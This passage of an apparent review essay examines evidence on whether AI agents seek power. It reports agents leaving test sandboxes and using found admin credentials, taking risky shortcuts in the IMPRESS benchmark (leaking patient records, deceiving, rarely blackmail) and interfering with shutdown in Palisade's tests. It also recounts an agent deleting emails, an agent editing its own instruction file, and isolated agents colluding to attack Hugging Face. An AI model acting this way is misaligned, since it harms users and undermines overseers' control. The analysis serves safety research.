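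$I$ is again mutual information, $s_*$ is a state at some random later time, and the formula averages over the situations the agent meets. This is hard to compute from text because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words. Song and colleagues therefore convert the text into numerical representations in which similar descriptions are close together. They train one network score to predict later text from the current text and action, and another from the current text alone. The difference between the scores estimates the action's influence.

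In two simple games where the researchers could also calculate influence directly, their estimates ranked situations in nearly the same order as the direct calculations. Agents with more influence also tended to do better at their tasks. When agents in a grid game no longer reasoned before acting, their influence fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The estimate closely tracked performance in three of four kinds of web task, but not in online shopping, perhaps because those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices.

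Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could reveal when an agent gains access to something important. They hid the username and password for a shop's administration page elsewhere on the site. GPT-4o found them and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True influence can't be negative, so the negative score reflects the method's error.) A monitor could therefore use the measure to flag important gains in access without a list of every kind that matters.

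But the agent needed to log in to do its assigned task, so the test doesn't show that GPT-4o seeks power. The measure also doesn't distinguish permitted logins from forbidden ones, and it can give an incompetent agent a high score. Small models working as shop assistants invented many invalid commands, and the resulting variety of error messages raised their estimated influence.

During tasks on a copy of the discussion site Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test server for real websites in 40% of its runs. It had an assigned task, and leaving didn't help it succeed. The simplest explanation is that the agent was confused and the test's boundary was too weak to stop it.

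### Risky shortcuts in ordinary work

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language-model agents with a benchmark called IMPRESS. Each scenario describes an ordinary workplace, with no malicious request and at least one safe way to act. In one, an AI system summarises patient records in an overwhelmed hospital. It can keep working normally or send the records to an outside service to work faster.

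On average, the agents took the risky action in 20.9% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 10.7% for Claude 4.5 to 25.6% for Qwen3 1.7B. Another language model judged the results. Human reviewers checked 60 of them and agreed 95% of the time on whether the agent had taken a risky action.

The rates differed greatly by type of harm. Agents disclosed sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios designed to tempt them to do so and deceived someone in 37.0%, but used blackmail in only 0.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that models easily recognise blackmail as forbidden, while sharing a file under time pressure can look like good service.

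They call the problem "intrinsic" because nobody asks for the harmful action. The term doesn't mean the agent has a harmful drive of its own. In 16 of the 20 failures they examined closely, the agent had put a secondary aim such as speed or convenience ahead of safety. It was usually taking a shortcut towards the job it had been given.

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 chose risky actions more often than it approved of them. When asked to judge the risky action, it approved in 3.25% of cases. It chose the risky action over a safe one in 13.5% of cases, and the rate rose to 20% when it had to act in the full scenario. This weakens Thorstad's argument based on GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours.

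The safeguards did little. Chen and colleagues added an instruction to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour and reran 400 scenarios with GPT-4.1:

| | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Risky without the instruction | 80 |
| Became safe with it | about 32 |
| Became risky with it | about 20 |
| Risky with the instruction | 68 |

Some of these changes were probably due to chance, because a model can act differently each time it runs the same scenario. In other tests, the rate ranged from 18.5% to 20.5% as the randomness of the model's word choice changed, so a fall from 20% to 17% is a small improvement. Describing the agent as risk-averse reduced the rate by the same amount, while describing it as risk-tolerant raised the rate to 25.75%.

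A guardrail filter, Llama Guard 4, performed even worse. It checked the records of what the agent had done and flagged about six of the 400 as unsafe, only one of which was among the 80 that the judge had marked as risky. Llama Guard 4 is a general filter, and sending patient records to an outside service may look harmless if the filter has no information about who is allowed to see them. The result is a reason to be cautious about such filters, but it doesn't test the kind of guardrail Bengio proposes, which would check an action before the agent takes it.

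### Whether models accept shutdown

Some IMPRESS scenarios gave the agent a reason to resist being shut down or restricted. The agents took the risky action in 15.8% of these, the lowest rate for any of the five motives tested. The highest was 26.0%, for scenarios that rewarded saving effort. Chen and colleagues think safety training may have covered shutdown more thoroughly. Because the scenario's writers supplied the motive, and the risky action could be something other than resisting shutdown, such as deceiving a colleague, the 15.8% doesn't measure how often models refuse to be switched off.

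In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, tested more directly whether language models would allow a shutdown. It gave them a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown so they could finish, in some cases despite an instruction to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the models had been given conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let the shutdown happen. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested complied. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models and found less interference, though some models still resisted.

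Neither side's results show that the models want to survive, because every model had an assigned task and training rewards models for finishing tasks. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot is similar, but the robot resists being unplugged because it plans ahead, whereas a language model might only have learned to remove obstacles. Better wording should solve most of the problem if the main cause is unclear instructions, but wording alone may fail when the stakes are higher if the models have learned to finish tasks no matter what.

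### Incidents outside the test

OpenClaw is a program that lets a language model act on a user's accounts. Sheth and colleagues describe a user who told an OpenClaw agent to ask before acting on a real email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the program condensed it to make room, which removed the instruction to ask first. The agent continued its task and began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

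The agent deleted emails because it had lost the instruction that limited what it could do. Nothing in the account suggests that it had its own reasons for deleting them or was trying to avoid being stopped. Still, there was a small loss of control while the user couldn't halt it. An instruction stored in the same memory as everything else is a fragile safeguard, whatever the agent's goals are.

A second OpenClaw case is harder to explain. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an agent scheduling a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, the file that sets out how it should behave. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. If nobody asked for this, the agent came closer to setting its own direction than in any other incident here. But Sheth and colleagues also describe add-ons that let OpenClaw agents change their own instructions and memory without asking,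 and the agent may have been following a general request to improve itself. Sheth and colleagues report both cases secondhand, so the details are less certain than the experimental results.

In the largest incident, agents that OpenAI was evaluating in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

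METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

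The agents were trying to understand how the test they were taking was scored, which could help them do well on it. The attack therefore fits the pursuit of an assigned task better than it fits curiosity. It also fits Bostrom's prediction that agents will seek knowledge because it is useful. The safeguards failed in two ways. The agents weren't isolated, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to them.

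### What caused each case

The causes below are judgements from the available accounts, and some cases could have more than one.

| Case | Did a person assign the task? | Most likely cause | What happened to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models left alone with a memory | No | Habits from training, and partly the prompt | Held, but the models hardly tested them |
| Agents given public-service records | No, in most runs | Habits from training | Mostly held, with few attempts to escape |
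| The "uh-oh moment" | No | Unclear, perhaps the reward for hard puzzles | Not tested |
| Refusals lost through training on self-made tasks | No | Side effect of further training | Weakened |
| Refusals lost through new memories or workflows | Yes | Pursuit of success at the task | Weakened, and prompts only partly restored them |
| Removal of the false-claim markers | Yes | Pursuit of a score, with the detector left in reach | Failed, but researchers noticed |
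| Risky shortcuts in IMPRESS | Yes | Pursuit of the task | The instruction helped slightly, the filter hardly at all |
| Interference with shutdown | Yes | Pursuit of the task, perhaps with unclear instructions | Failed in some runs |
| Deleted emails | Yes | Lost instruction | Failed |
| Agent that edited its own instructions | Unclear | Unclear | Nobody noticed for two weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Pursuit of the task, with poor isolation | Failed until OpenAI contained the agents |

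None of these cases clearly shows an agent taking power from people because of a self-directed drive. Hardly any of the agents had such a drive, so few of the cases could have shown this. The agents left without a task did little harm, but they had little access and little reason to persist, so they didn't meet the conditions under which a drive becomes a threat.

The cases are more informative about safeguards, since a curious agent could also lose an instruction when its memory fills up or get out of a poorly isolated test environment. An agent with a lasting drive might be harder to contain, because it could keep looking for such weaknesses after a task-driven agent would have finished.
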